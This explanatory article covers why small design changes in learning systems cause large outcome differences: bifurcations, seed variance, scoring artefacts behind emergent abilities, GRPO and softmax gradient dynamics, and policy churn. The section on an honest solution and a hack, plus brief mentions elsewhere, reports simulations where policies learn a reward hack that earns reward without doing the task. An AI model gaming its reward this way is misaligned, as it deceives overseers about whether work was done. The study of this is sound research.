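# Sharp performance changes from small design changes in learning systems, and the reliability of learned agents

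## What a sharp change in a learning system is

Machine-learning systems get their abilities from training, during which a program adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights, in response to data. Designers choose the settings for training, and a small change to one setting usually has a small effect on the result, but sometimes the effect is large. One system can learn to solve a task that another never learns, even when the two differ only in one setting, one line of code, or the random number used to start training.

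Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, has a reputation for sharp performance changes after small design changes. This is partly because the program produces its own training data. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out that the quality of those data depends on what the program has already learned. This sensitivity matters for reliability because a good score for one trained program may be weak evidence about the next program the same procedure produces.

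### Policies, returns and values

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes a state (the position of a robot's joints, say, or the text so far), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

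return = R1 + g R2 + g² R3 + …

The discount factor g lies between 0 and 1. Patterson and colleagues use a small maze as a running example. The only reward is a 1 at the goal, and g is 0.99, so an agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps has a return of roughly 0.85.

The value of a state is the return to expect, on average, from that state onward under a given policy. Agents rarely know it, so many algorithms keep a value estimate and correct it as they go. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, illustrate with a stock-market forecast. Someone who predicts every day where the index will stand at the end of the year, and who one day has to cut the prediction sharply, can infer at once that the earlier predictions were probably too high. There is no need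 to wait for December. In the same way the learner replaces its estimate for the current state with

old estimate + a × (reward + g × estimate for next state − old estimate)

where a is the step size. The part "reward + g × estimate for next state" is the target. Q-learning, one of the most popular algorithms in the field, applies the same correction to pairs of a state and an action, and builds the target from the best-looking action in the next state. Either way, the learner corrects one guess with another guess. That saves a great deal of time, and it also lets errors feed on themselves.

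Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent makes some attempts, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that did better than a baseline and lowers the probability of actions that did worse. The margin over the baseline is the advantage. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of this kind, a second model estimates the baseline; group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no such model, as *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) notes in its summary of the two. GRPO dates from 2024 and is now in wide use for training language models. It samples several attempts at one problem and rewards each by how far it beats the group's average. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the version for problems with a checkable answer, where an attempt earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise:

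advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. Every step in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether it was a lucky guess or sound reasoning. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that problem. The full method also limits how much an update can improve the objective by shifting the policy's probabilities, and it often adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

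### Recipe, run and trained agent

People say "the algorithm solved the maze" when they mean that one program solved it once. Patterson and colleagues explain the difference through an analogy with laboratory rats. An individual agent in its environment corresponds to one rat in a maze. An algorithm with all its settings chosen corresponds to a subspecies, whose members share typical traits but still differ. An algorithm whose settings are still open is more like a whole species.

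The recipe is everything the designers fix before training except the random seed: the algorithm, the network's architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the step size), the code, the data and the numerical precision. The seed is the number that determines the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A run is one execution of the recipe from start to finish, and the trained agent is the fixed policy it produces. One recipe can therefore produce any number of trained agents, one per run.

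Those agents can differ considerably. Patterson and colleagues name two main sources of the variation: the random initial weights and the particular stream of experience each agent meets. They trained 30 agents on their maze with the same recipe, and the best and worst learning curves differed widely, even though every agent had the capacity to find a near-optimal route. A claim about a recipe describes the whole population of agents it can produce, and a single run samples only one of them.

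### Bifurcation, and a case that can be worked exactly

The clearest kind of sharp change is a bifurcation, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems for a qualitative change in the long-run outcome when a parameter passes a critical value. *Bifurcation Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Selten's Horse Game* (Lazaric, Munoz de Cote and colleagues, 2008) gives the background. Over most of a parameter's range, a small change in the parameter shifts the outcome slightly without changing its character, but at a bifurcation point an arbitrarily small change alters that character, for instance from settling down to never settling.

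A problem with two states and a single weight shows the whole thing. Sutton and colleagues use it and credit it to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The learner estimates the value of the first state as w and the value of the second as 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and the reward is zero. Suppose the learner updates only the first state. The target is 0 + g × 2w, the old estimate is w, and so each update changes w to

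w + a(2gw − w) = w × (1 + a(2g − 1))

The multiplier is below 1 when g is below one half, so w shrinks towards zero, which is the right answer if no rewards come later either. If g is above one half, the multiplier is above 1 and w grows without limit. The step size a affects how fast w changes but, unless it is enormous, not whether w shrinks or grows.

With a = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.998 at g = 0.49 and 1.002 at g = 0.51. Starting from w = 1:

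| Updates | w at g = 0.49 | w at g = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.000000002 | 476 million |

The sharpness of a change depends on how long the learners train. These learners look the same on a plot after ten updates, but after ten thousand, one has found the answer and the other is wildly wrong. A claim that two recipes behave the same is therefore incomplete unless it includes how long they ran.

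Changing a discount factor normally changes the values the learner should estimate, because it changes how much future rewards count. In this example every reward is zero, so the correct values are zero at any g, including those at which learning fails.

The set-up requires the learner to keep updating the first state without ever updating the second. An agent that learns about the policy it is following must leave the second state after entering it, and the update on leaving pulls w back down. The problem arises in off-policy learning, where one policy generates the data and the learner evaluates another. *TD Convergence* (2023) examines a fuller version in which the second state ends the episode with some probability q and otherwise repeats. If the learner gives both states equal weight and solves for the best-fitting w in each round, the paper's equations imply that each round multiplies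 w by g(6 − 4q)/5. With q = 0.1, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.89. With q at 0.25 or more, it is at least 1, so no permitted g causes divergence. A second design choice can therefore move a critical value, or push it out of the range that anyone would use.

*Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves something similar for a broader class of problems. Learning converges if the discount factor stays under a bound, which gets lower as the policy that gathers the data differs more from the policy being evaluated. This guarantee is weaker than a proof that learning fails above the bound.

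Bifurcations also occur when no estimate diverges. Lazaric and colleagues studied three Q-learning agents playing a small game against one another. They used equations for an idealised, continuous-time version of the algorithm and varied a single payoff, p. At p = 5, the agents settle near one joint strategy wherever they start. Between p = 3.17 and p = 3.05, the system passes through four bifurcations, and below that range the agents settle on a different strategy. In part of the range, there are two possible long-run outcomes, and the agents' initial strategies determine which one occurs. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is called its basin. Near one of the critical values, the agents cycle forever but stay at one point of the cycle for so long that a finite simulation can look like convergence. In a preliminary analysis, the bifurcations disappeared when the agents explored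 more.

Chaos differs from a bifurcation, which occurs when a parameter changes. In a chaotic system, the parameters stay fixed, and two nearly identical starting states separate exponentially fast, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) describes two states that differ by one unit of floating-point precision, where the same actions lead to a high reward from one and to failure from the other.

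### Four things that can look like a jump

When a graph of performance against some setting is flat, jumps, and then is flat again, the setting may have a critical value, but the jump could also have other causes.

An apparent jump may instead be a steep but smooth change, which is probably common. In the two-state problem, after exactly 1,000 updates with a = 0.1, the final w is a smooth function of g, and each 0.01 increase in g multiplies it by about seven. Raising g from 0.51 to 0.53 increases w from 7.4 to nearly 400, with no critical value in between and no change in the kind of outcome. A coarse sweep of g would make this look like a jump. A finer sweep would show the values in between, and running more updates would show whether there is a value of g on either side of which the results keep moving apart.

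When an outcome is all-or-nothing, training runs with the same settings and different random seeds fall into two groups, success and failure, with few in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the results formed a high cluster and a low one. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. Most studies of scale train only one model per size, so they may draw a run from the low cluster at one size and from the high cluster at the next, and then report a jump at a size where nothing special happens.

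The same experiments also contain a real threshold. No seed succeeded with fewer than three layers, and the high cluster appeared abruptly at three. This critical value was well below the size at which the typical run began to succeed. The same graph can therefore show an all-or-nothing outcome and a critical value in different places, but seeing both requires many seeds per setting.

An apparent jump can also come from the scoring. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this for "emergent abilities", skills that seem to be absent from smaller language models and present in larger ones. Suppose a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, and a test counts an answer only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the score is about p^L. For answers of ten tokens, p = 0.5 gives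 a score of 0.001, p = 0.8 gives 0.11, p = 0.9 gives 0.35 and p = 0.99 gives 0.90. As p rises steadily, the score stays near zero at first and then increases sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers with a measure that gives partial credit, and performance rose gradually with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict score but used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In a large collection of benchmark tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had marked as emergent appeared under one of two pass/fail metrics.

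That is good evidence that scoring produces many apparent jumps, but the evidence does not cover all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted performance on two sets of multiple-choice exams against how well the model predicts text, and found that the tipping point remained when accuracy was replaced with two continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps. Four models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, too low to count, although most readers would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

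Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether a threshold in the scoring had produced their two clusters. They replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The two clusters remained, so a scoring threshold cannot have caused them. This check takes little compute because it reuses existing outputs, and it should be done before a sharp change is described as a bifurcation.

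A jump that comes from scoring can still matter in practice. If a customer needs all ten steps of a job done correctly, the success rate that matters is p^L, which does jump. That jump does not imply a sudden change inside the learner.

### When two learners count as near-identical

A sharp change needs a small cause, and "small" is hard to define. The number of characters edited is a poor measure. Typing a minus instead of a plus in a policy-gradient update changes one character, but it creates a different algorithm, which makes the learner's worst actions more likely. Its failure is unsurprising and isn't evidence of fragility. Renaming every variable in a program, on the other hand, can alter half the file without changing the learner.

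In the two-state problem, the typo reverses a sign and changes the multiplier to 1 − a(2g − 1), which is what the correct rule gives with a discount factor of 1 − g. When g is 0.51, the typo is therefore exactly equivalent to lowering g to 0.49. When g is 0.9, it is equivalent to lowering g to 0.1. The same edit to the code can be equivalent to a tiny or a huge change in the discount factor, depending on the value of g.

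Distance between parameters is a better measure when the settings are numbers with a natural scale, though someone has to choose the scale. Adding 0.001 to a step size of 0.001 doubles it, but adding the same amount to a step size of 0.100 raises it by only 1%. The measure can fail outright for the weights of a trained network, because reordering the hidden units, along with their connections, can change the list of weights greatly without changing the function the network computes.

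Distance in behaviour, measured for example by the share of situations in which two agents choose the same action, is closer to what users care about, but it depends on which situations the tester tries. It also cannot define a small cause, because if two learners produce trained agents that behave alike, there has been no sharp change. Comparing the learners after a single update from the same start does not solve this problem, because at g = 0.49 and g = 0.51 the first updates are tiny but already point in opposite directions.

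The learners at 0.49 and 0.51 both move their estimates towards their targets, while the learner with the typo moves its estimate away. That seems the best reason for calling the typo a different algorithm, even where the arithmetic is the same. It is a judgement about what the rule is for, and measuring the size of the change in the code can't settle it.

Many real changes fall in between. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant of GRPO that, among other things, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. This is a trivial deletion in code, and the rule keeps the same aim, but it changes which problems dominate the learning. With the division, a lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a success in a group where half succeed. Without it, the advantages are 0.875 and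 0.5, so the lone success counts 1.75 times as much as the other instead of 2.65 times. There is no general answer to whether recipes that differ in this way are near-identical, so a usable claim has to specify how far apart the recipes are, such as "the same recipe with different seeds", "discount factors 0.02 apart" or "one normalising term removed".

### A failure to learn, or a new right answer

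When a small design change has a large, real effect, the learner may not be at fault, because the change may have altered which behaviour is best. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for undergraduates, gives an unusually clean example.

The world is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal, which gives a reward of +10, is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two cells are pits that end the episode with a reward of −10, and the nearer one is four steps from the start. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor g is 0.95. With these rewards, Q-learning finds the goal. Students then change only the reward for falling into a pit, from −10 to +5. With this change, the trained agent walks into a pit in all 10 seeds.

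The agent favors the pit because it explores too little, even though the goal is worth more. Counting discounts and step costs, the route to the goal is worth 6.38 from the start, and the route to the pit is worth 0.857 × 5 − 0.285, or about 4.0. Jueng confirmed that the optimal policy still goes to the goal by using value iteration, which computes the optimal policy exactly when the whole task is known. The agent falls into the pit early and often, and each fall ends the episode, so it hardly ever gets far enough to discover that the goal is better.

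With a pit reward of +20, the trained agents take the same path as at +5, again in 10 of 10 seeds. This time the path is optimal, because the designer wrote a reward that favours the unwanted behaviour. The pit route is worth 16.86, and the policy computed by value iteration also takes it. The two cases can't be told apart from the agent's path, and Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 result as reward hacking, in which an agent maximises the reward as written against the designer's intention.

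The optimal policy itself changes abruptly at a pit reward of 7.774, where the two routes are worth the same. Just below that reward, the best policy crosses the whole grid, and just above it, the best policy enters the nearest pit. The best attainable return changes smoothly, from 6.38 at a pit reward of 7.7 to 6.40 at 7.8.

The learner switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward well below 7.774. It reaches the goal when the pit's reward is −10 and misses it when the reward is +5, so the switch lies between those values. The switching point probably also depends on the length of training, which was 600 episodes here. Tabular Q-learning is proven to converge to the optimum as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so with enough training the agent at +5 should eventually choose the goal over the pit.

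Comparing the learned policy with the optimal one shows whether the learner is broken or the task has changed. With 25 cells this takes a couple of minutes, but it requires a complete description of the task and enough computing power to solve it. Nobody has the optimal policy for a robot, or for a language model working through a long job, so ten runs out of ten ending in the pit could mean either a broken learner or a changed task.

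## How training turns small differences into large ones

In the five-by-five grid, the agent fell into the pit so often in its early episodes that it collected almost no evidence about the goal, and training on this data reinforced the behaviour that produced it. This feedback loop is specific to reinforcement learning, where the policy's actions determine which states and rewards the agent records, and those records train the policy.

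A supervised learner trains on a fixed collection of labelled examples, so mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change the data it trains on later. In reinforcement learning, the observations depend on the learner, because its policy generates the actions that lead to them (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*).

The loop corrects some mistakes and preserves others. An agent that overrates an action keeps trying it and finds out that it is poor, but an agent that underrates an action seldom tries it, so the evidence that would change its estimate arrives slowly or never.

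### The softmax policy gradient

In policy-gradient methods, the loop shows up in a short formula. Take a single decision among K actions, where action i earns the reward ri. The policy has one adjustable parameter zi for each action, and the softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities:

pi = exp(zi) / (exp(z1) + … + exp(zK))

The average reward is m = p1 r1 + … + pK rK. Gradient ascent moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on m. If zi rises by a tiny amount h, then pi rises by h × pi(1 − pi), and every other probability pj falls by h × pi pj. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives

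effect of zi on m = pi(1 − pi)ri − (sum of pi pj rj over the other actions) = pi × (ri − m)

The last step works because summing pi pj rj over all actions j, including i, gives pi × m. The term ri − m is the action's advantage, so each parameter moves in proportion to the product of its action's probability and advantage. The probability matters because the policy learns about an action by taking it, and an action it takes twice as often supplies twice as many samples.

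### Two equally good actions

Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.11, 0.09 and 0.80 and rewards 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.20, so the first two actions both have an advantage of 0.80. In units of the step size, the first parameter moves by 0.11 × 0.80 = 0.088, the second by 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.072, and the third by −0.16. The first action's parameter increases more than the second's because the first action was already more probable, even though both actions are equally good.

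Under the softmax, the logarithm of p1/p2 is z1 − z2, which grows at the rate (p1 − p2) × (1 − m). That rate is positive as long as the first action is more likely than the second and the policy still fails sometimes. Growth in the ratio keeps the first action more likely, so the ratio never stops growing. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of options. The probabilities of options with less than the best reward fall to zero, and any initial difference in probability among those with the best reward keeps widening.

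The three-action case has an exact solution. Let d be the difference between the two good actions' shares of the successes, which starts at 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. As training proceeds, d³/(1 − d²)² rises in exact proportion to the odds of success, m/(1 − m). With a step size of 0.1, this gives:

| Success rate | Share from first action | Share from second action | Updates (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
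| 20% | 55% | 45% | 0 |
| 50% | 58% | 42% | 40 |
| 90% | 66% | 34% | 130 |
| 99% | 78% | 22% | 720 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10% | 5,800 |

Most of the divergence happens after the success rate has nearly stopped improving. Someone watching only the reward would think training had finished after a few hundred updates, even though the policy was still losing one of its two solutions.

After any fixed number of updates, the policy is a smooth function of where it started. If the starting probabilities are 0.101 and 0.099 instead, the two shares are still only 58% and 42% when the success rate reaches 99.9%. A sharp boundary appears only in the limit of endless training, at exactly equal starting probabilities. It separates two basins of attraction, and in each one a different action's probability approaches 1.

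The ratio grows only under some update rules, and published analyses disagree about whether it grows under GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with the plain softmax gradient and finds that the correct solution with the highest initial probability comes to dominate the others. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO as giving equal scores to equally good solutions, which keeps their ratio fixed on average. The disagreement seems to come from an extra factor of probability in the plain gradient. Rad and colleagues show that this factor disappears if the algorithm also penalises each update for moving the policy's probabilities too far.

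A penalty for drifting from a reference model has a similar effect. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that, with such a penalty, each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. Common correct answers gain more in absolute terms, but the ratios between them and the rarer ones don't change. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) finds that the variety of GRPO's solutions collapses without the penalty and can't exceed its initial level with it. Removing the penalty to speed up learning may therefore also change whether the policy keeps several solutions.

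These results concern policies with a separate parameter for each solution. A language model's solutions share billions of weights, so making one more likely can make others more likely too. Training still selects the higher-reward option in at least one real network. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer under two names with roughly equal probability, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions that only one persona answered. That persona's probability rose to about 1, averaged over five seeds. The experiment doesn't test what happens when both options earn the same reward.

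### How small batches create a lottery

The calculation so far uses the exact average over everything the policy might do. In practice, an algorithm samples a few attempts and estimates each action's probability from the share of attempts in which it occurred. Suppose two good actions are tied at a probability of 0.10 each, and a bad action has the remaining 0.80. In a group of eight attempts, there is a 17% chance that none succeeds, in which case the policy learns nothing from the group. There is a 34% chance that exactly one succeeds, and which of the two good actions it used is then purely a matter of chance.

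Under GRPO, the only successful sample in the group has an advantage of 2.65. Averaged over the group, this raises the parameter for its action by 0.33 times the step size, while the other good action's parameter does not change. With a step size of 1, the ratio of the two actions' probabilities goes from 1 to 1.39 in one update. The exact gradient would have kept the two probabilities equal at every update.

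*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this process to a Pólya urn, a classic model in probability theory. Someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Early draws change the odds of all later ones. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

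Luck matters less when groups are larger. Rad and colleagues liken the sampling noise to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The noise is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so at the same step size, groups of 32 attempts have half the noise of groups of eight. Engineers often choose these settings to save compute, but the settings also affect how much two runs of the same recipe differ.

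Geodesic, a research group that studies how a language model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the outcome, simulated this process in 2026. Its toy policy chose among three actions, two of which had the same high reward. With the exact gradient, whichever good action was more likely at the start came to dominate. Geodesic then started many sampled runs with the two good actions equally likely. With small batches and large steps, the runs spread out widely, some finishing close to one good action and some close to the other. With larger batches, smaller steps and more updates, they spread less.

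Sampling can make a policy settle on one of several equally good actions, which loses no reward, but it can also make the policy settle on a worse action. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that this depends on the update rule. They compared the plain softmax gradient with the natural policy gradient, a faster method on which PPO is loosely based. When updates use exact averages, both methods reach the best action, and the natural gradient does so exponentially fast. When each update uses one sampled action, the plain gradient still converges to the best action, but the natural gradient has some chance of settling on any action.

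The natural gradient fails because it makes large updates when it samples rare actions. To keep the average update correct, it divides the sampled reward by the action's probability. Suppose a mediocre action has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1. With a step size of 1, a single sample raises its parameter by 8, and its probability jumps to about 0.997. Each further sample of it makes the other actions rarer, so the chance that the policy ever samples another action is about half a percent.

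Mei and colleagues also proved that no method can escape this trade-off without outside information about which action is best. A method that is certain to reach the best action can close the gap no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, so any faster method must sometimes fail. They use this result to explain why practical methods are so sensitive to their random starting points, and they suggest training an ensemble, since the chance that every member fails shrinks as the ensemble grows. Their proofs assume that the agent observes rewards without noise. Similar luck affects language models. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), one run can succeed while another with an identical configuration fails.

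### An honest solution and a hack

Geodesic also simulated a choice between two solutions with different rewards. The honest solution attempts the task properly, but the model can only succeed 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8. The hacking solution always earns a reward of 1 without doing the task. A third action fails and earns less than either.

The gradient formula shows how the lower-reward solution can grow faster. Suppose the honest solution earns 0.8, the hack earns 1 and failure earns 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80 for them respectively. The average reward is 0.17. The honest parameter moves by 0.15 × 0.63 = 0.095, and the hack's by 0.05 × 0.83 = 0.042. The hack has the larger advantage, but the honest solution is three times as common, so its parameter grows faster.

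That lead doesn't last. Once the policy no longer fails and chooses the honest solution 95% of the time and the hack 5%, its average reward is 0.81. The honest solution earns slightly less than that, so its parameter falls by 0.0095 and the hack's rises by the same amount. In Geodesic's exact-gradient simulations, policies that started with equal probabilities for both solutions moved towards the hack, while policies that started with the hack suppressed learned the honest solution first. With enough further training, those policies would switch to the hack too, because this model always ends at the highest reward under the exact gradient.

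The choice of how long to train then determines which kind of agent results. Two recipes that differ only in when training stops could produce an honest agent and a hacking one, and the honest agent would score lower.

When Geodesic replaced the exact gradient with small sampled batches, outcomes varied widely between runs from some starting points. Runs sometimes learned the hack because they happened to sample it early, even from starts where the exact gradient led to the honest solution in the same amount of training. A favourable start made the honest solution more likely but did not guarantee it.

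Geodesic describes these models as aids to intuition and stresses that they don't prove language models behave this way. Each model has three options, one task and a softmax with a separate parameter per option. Geodesic also asks whether the conclusions would hold with more actions, several tasks or a different way of representing the policy. It applies the same arithmetic to hidden motives that earn equal rewards, again assuming that motives compete as separate options.

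### Predicting a behaviour from its starting frequency

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) applies much the same arithmetic to Beam, a real model with about 500 billion parameters. Reflection trains language models and releases their weights. Before reinforcement learning, it trained Beam on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Its researchers wanted to predict from the fine-tuned model which behaviours reinforcement learning would strengthen.

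Their starting point is that a behaviour present in a fraction f of attempts, with an average advantage A, gains log-weight c × f × A per batch. This is the softmax rule again, with c as a constant that reflects the training recipe. Now divide the attempts into those with the behaviour and those without it, and suppose that the behaviour's rewards are g standard deviations above the rest. Attempts with the behaviour then have an average advantage of g(1 − f), and the others have −gf. The log-odds L of the behaviour, which is the logarithm of f/(1 − f), changes at the rate

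dL/dt = 2c × g × f × (1 − f)

A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, becomes less common if g is negative, and stays at its starting frequency if g is zero. Reflection measured f and g before reinforcement learning began, using a few dozen groups of scored attempts. It fitted c on one completed run and reused that value for the others.

This equation implies that starting frequency strongly affects the outcome when training time is limited. If g stays constant, a behaviour takes nearly twice as long to reach half of all attempts from 1% as it does from 2%. If a run lasts until 2c × g × t reaches 60, a behaviour that starts at 2% ends at 68%, while one that starts at 1% ends at only 2.4%. The final frequency changes steeply but smoothly with the starting frequency. The equation Rad and colleagues derived for the growth of correct answers under GRPO contains the same squared factor,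 f²(1 − f)², which makes rare behaviours grow slowly at first.

Reflection tested a related equation for the reward across 318 training runs. In this equation, the reward rises at a rate of c times the standard deviation of the rewards within a group, so learning slows as the attempts' rewards become more alike. The predicted gains in the parts of the reward correlated with the actual gains at r = 0.79, which corresponds to about 62% of the variance. A simpler predictor, the ceiling set by the best of several attempts, reached only r = 0.46, or about 21%. This is a good result for a formula with one fitted constant, but it leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained, and all the runs come from one company's training system.

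The figure of 0.79 applies to gains in reward. For individual behaviours, Reflection claims only that the first equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less frequent under different reward functions. The company used these predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unnecessary formatting and overuse of templates.

Reflection also found that models with the same starting score can improve at very different rates. Its researchers rewrote the example reasoning in the fine-tuning data to make it shorter and less formulaic. The new model started with the same score as the old one on the company's conversation tests, but its score rose much faster under the same reinforcement-learning recipe.

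Zero is a true critical value of g, because behaviours on either side of it move in opposite directions. Rad and colleagues studied a practical case, in which an imperfect automatic checker grades the answers. The outcome depends on the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, their model learns; if it's negative, the model gets steadily worse; and if it's zero, the model only drifts randomly. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small language model learning to write Python. As predicted, its accuracy on held-out problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

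Above that threshold, noise mainly slows learning. When the difference falls from 1 to 0.5, learning needs roughly twice as many steps, but the model predicts the same final accuracy. A checker that accepts 55% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would therefore eventually train a good model, while one with those figures reversed would ruin it. This switch in outcome fits the definition of a bifurcation, whereas when two equally good actions slowly separate, training steadily amplifies differences that already exist.

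### Changing a single weight

Small differences also grow when a model's behaviour does not affect its training data. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied this in supervised learning in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to classify small images, paused at a chosen moment, copied the network and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks to the end on the same examples in the same order, with no other source of randomness, so any later difference had to come from that change.

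At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, had a detectable effect.

Kwok and colleagues measured divergence in four ways. First, they measured the distance between the two networks' weights. Second, they measured the loss barrier, which is how much the prediction error rises when the two networks' weights are blended in varying proportions. If it doesn't rise, the networks lie in the same low-error valley. Third, they measured the barrier again after trying to line up the hidden units, in case the networks differed only in the order of those units. Lining them up didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different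 functions. Fourth, they compared the networks' internal activity on the same images.

A natural explanation for the timing is that a tiny change early on can determine which valley the network enters, while a change of the same size leaves it there once it's well inside. Kwok and colleagues found that early sensitivity depends mainly on the state of the network, since changes in random directions also had large effects. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable, but even together they didn't eliminate the early sensitivity. The researchers leave the underlying causes open.

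Despite the study's title, the divergence wasn't chaotic in the strict sense, because neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. Training on a new task was usually far more stable when the network had already learned another one. For some language tasks, though, longer initial training made the networks more sensitive again.

A difference in weights is not evidence of a difference in performance. Kwok and colleagues trained the networks long enough to reach similar performance, so changing one weight produced a different network with much the same score. The distance between two networks' weights is also an unreliable guide to whether they are in different valleys. Distance was closely related to the barrier between networks in the image classifiers, but showed little or no relation to it in the fine-tuned language models.

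In reinforcement learning, different weights lead more directly to different results. Two networks with equal scores may still select different actions in a few states, and then they visit different states and train on different data. The supervised experiments leave out this second stage of amplification, so they can't show how large it is.

Results can also diverge temporarily when learning happens in stages. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The agent first learned to drift up and left, then to head straight for the corner region, and finally to go directly to the cheese wherever it was. Its shortfall from the best possible return dropped sharply at each transition. If one run reaches a transition slightly later than another, their scores will differ greatly for a while, even if both eventually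 learn the same policy.

Recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves at every time step, have a further source of sudden change. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) studied these networks in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*. Training can push such a network through a bifurcation, a point where its internal dynamics change qualitatively. Near that point, disturbances die away slowly, so the effect of a small change in the weights accumulates over many time steps. The error can drop abruptly there, and improving on one part of a task can worsen performance on another.

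### Policy churn

A trained agent's behaviour also depends on exactly when training stops. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often deep Q-learning agents' preferred actions change during training. These agents use a neural network to estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. On Atari games, a typical agent's preferred action changed in about 10% of states after a single update.

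Few practitioners expected the preferred action to change this often. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three inventors of the algorithm, how many updates it would take for the preferred action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000. At the measured rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in each state.

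Most of this change can't be improvement. In the game Pong, each update still changed about 5% of the agent's preferred actions after its performance had levelled off at what was arguably the best possible play.

Small differences grow partly because an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value can switch actions after a slight change in its estimates. If two actions have estimated values of 1.00 and 0.99, a shift of 0.02 in either estimate can reverse the choice. Schaul and colleagues found less churn when they used a variant of the algorithm that widens the gaps between values. The same thing happens when a language model always outputs its most likely next token. Barzdukas and colleagues found that this setting magnified small imbalances between their model's two personas.

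All states also share the same network, so an update based on 32 recorded steps shifts the estimates for other states too. Churn stayed high when Schaul and colleagues fixed the training data, and when they replaced the moving targets of temporal-difference learning with actual returns. It dropped sharply when they trained only a linear function of fixed features. They conclude that the most likely cause is deep learning with noisy updates, not anything specific to Q-learning.

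Churn can also help agents explore. Q-learning agents normally explore by taking occasional random actions. When Schaul and colleagues turned these off, the agents still learned well in many games, because their preferred actions changed so often that they tried many things anyway. When the researchers also made the agents act on an older copy of the network, which removed most of the churn from their behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. A change that makes training look steadier can therefore leave an agent with too little variety in its actions to learn well.

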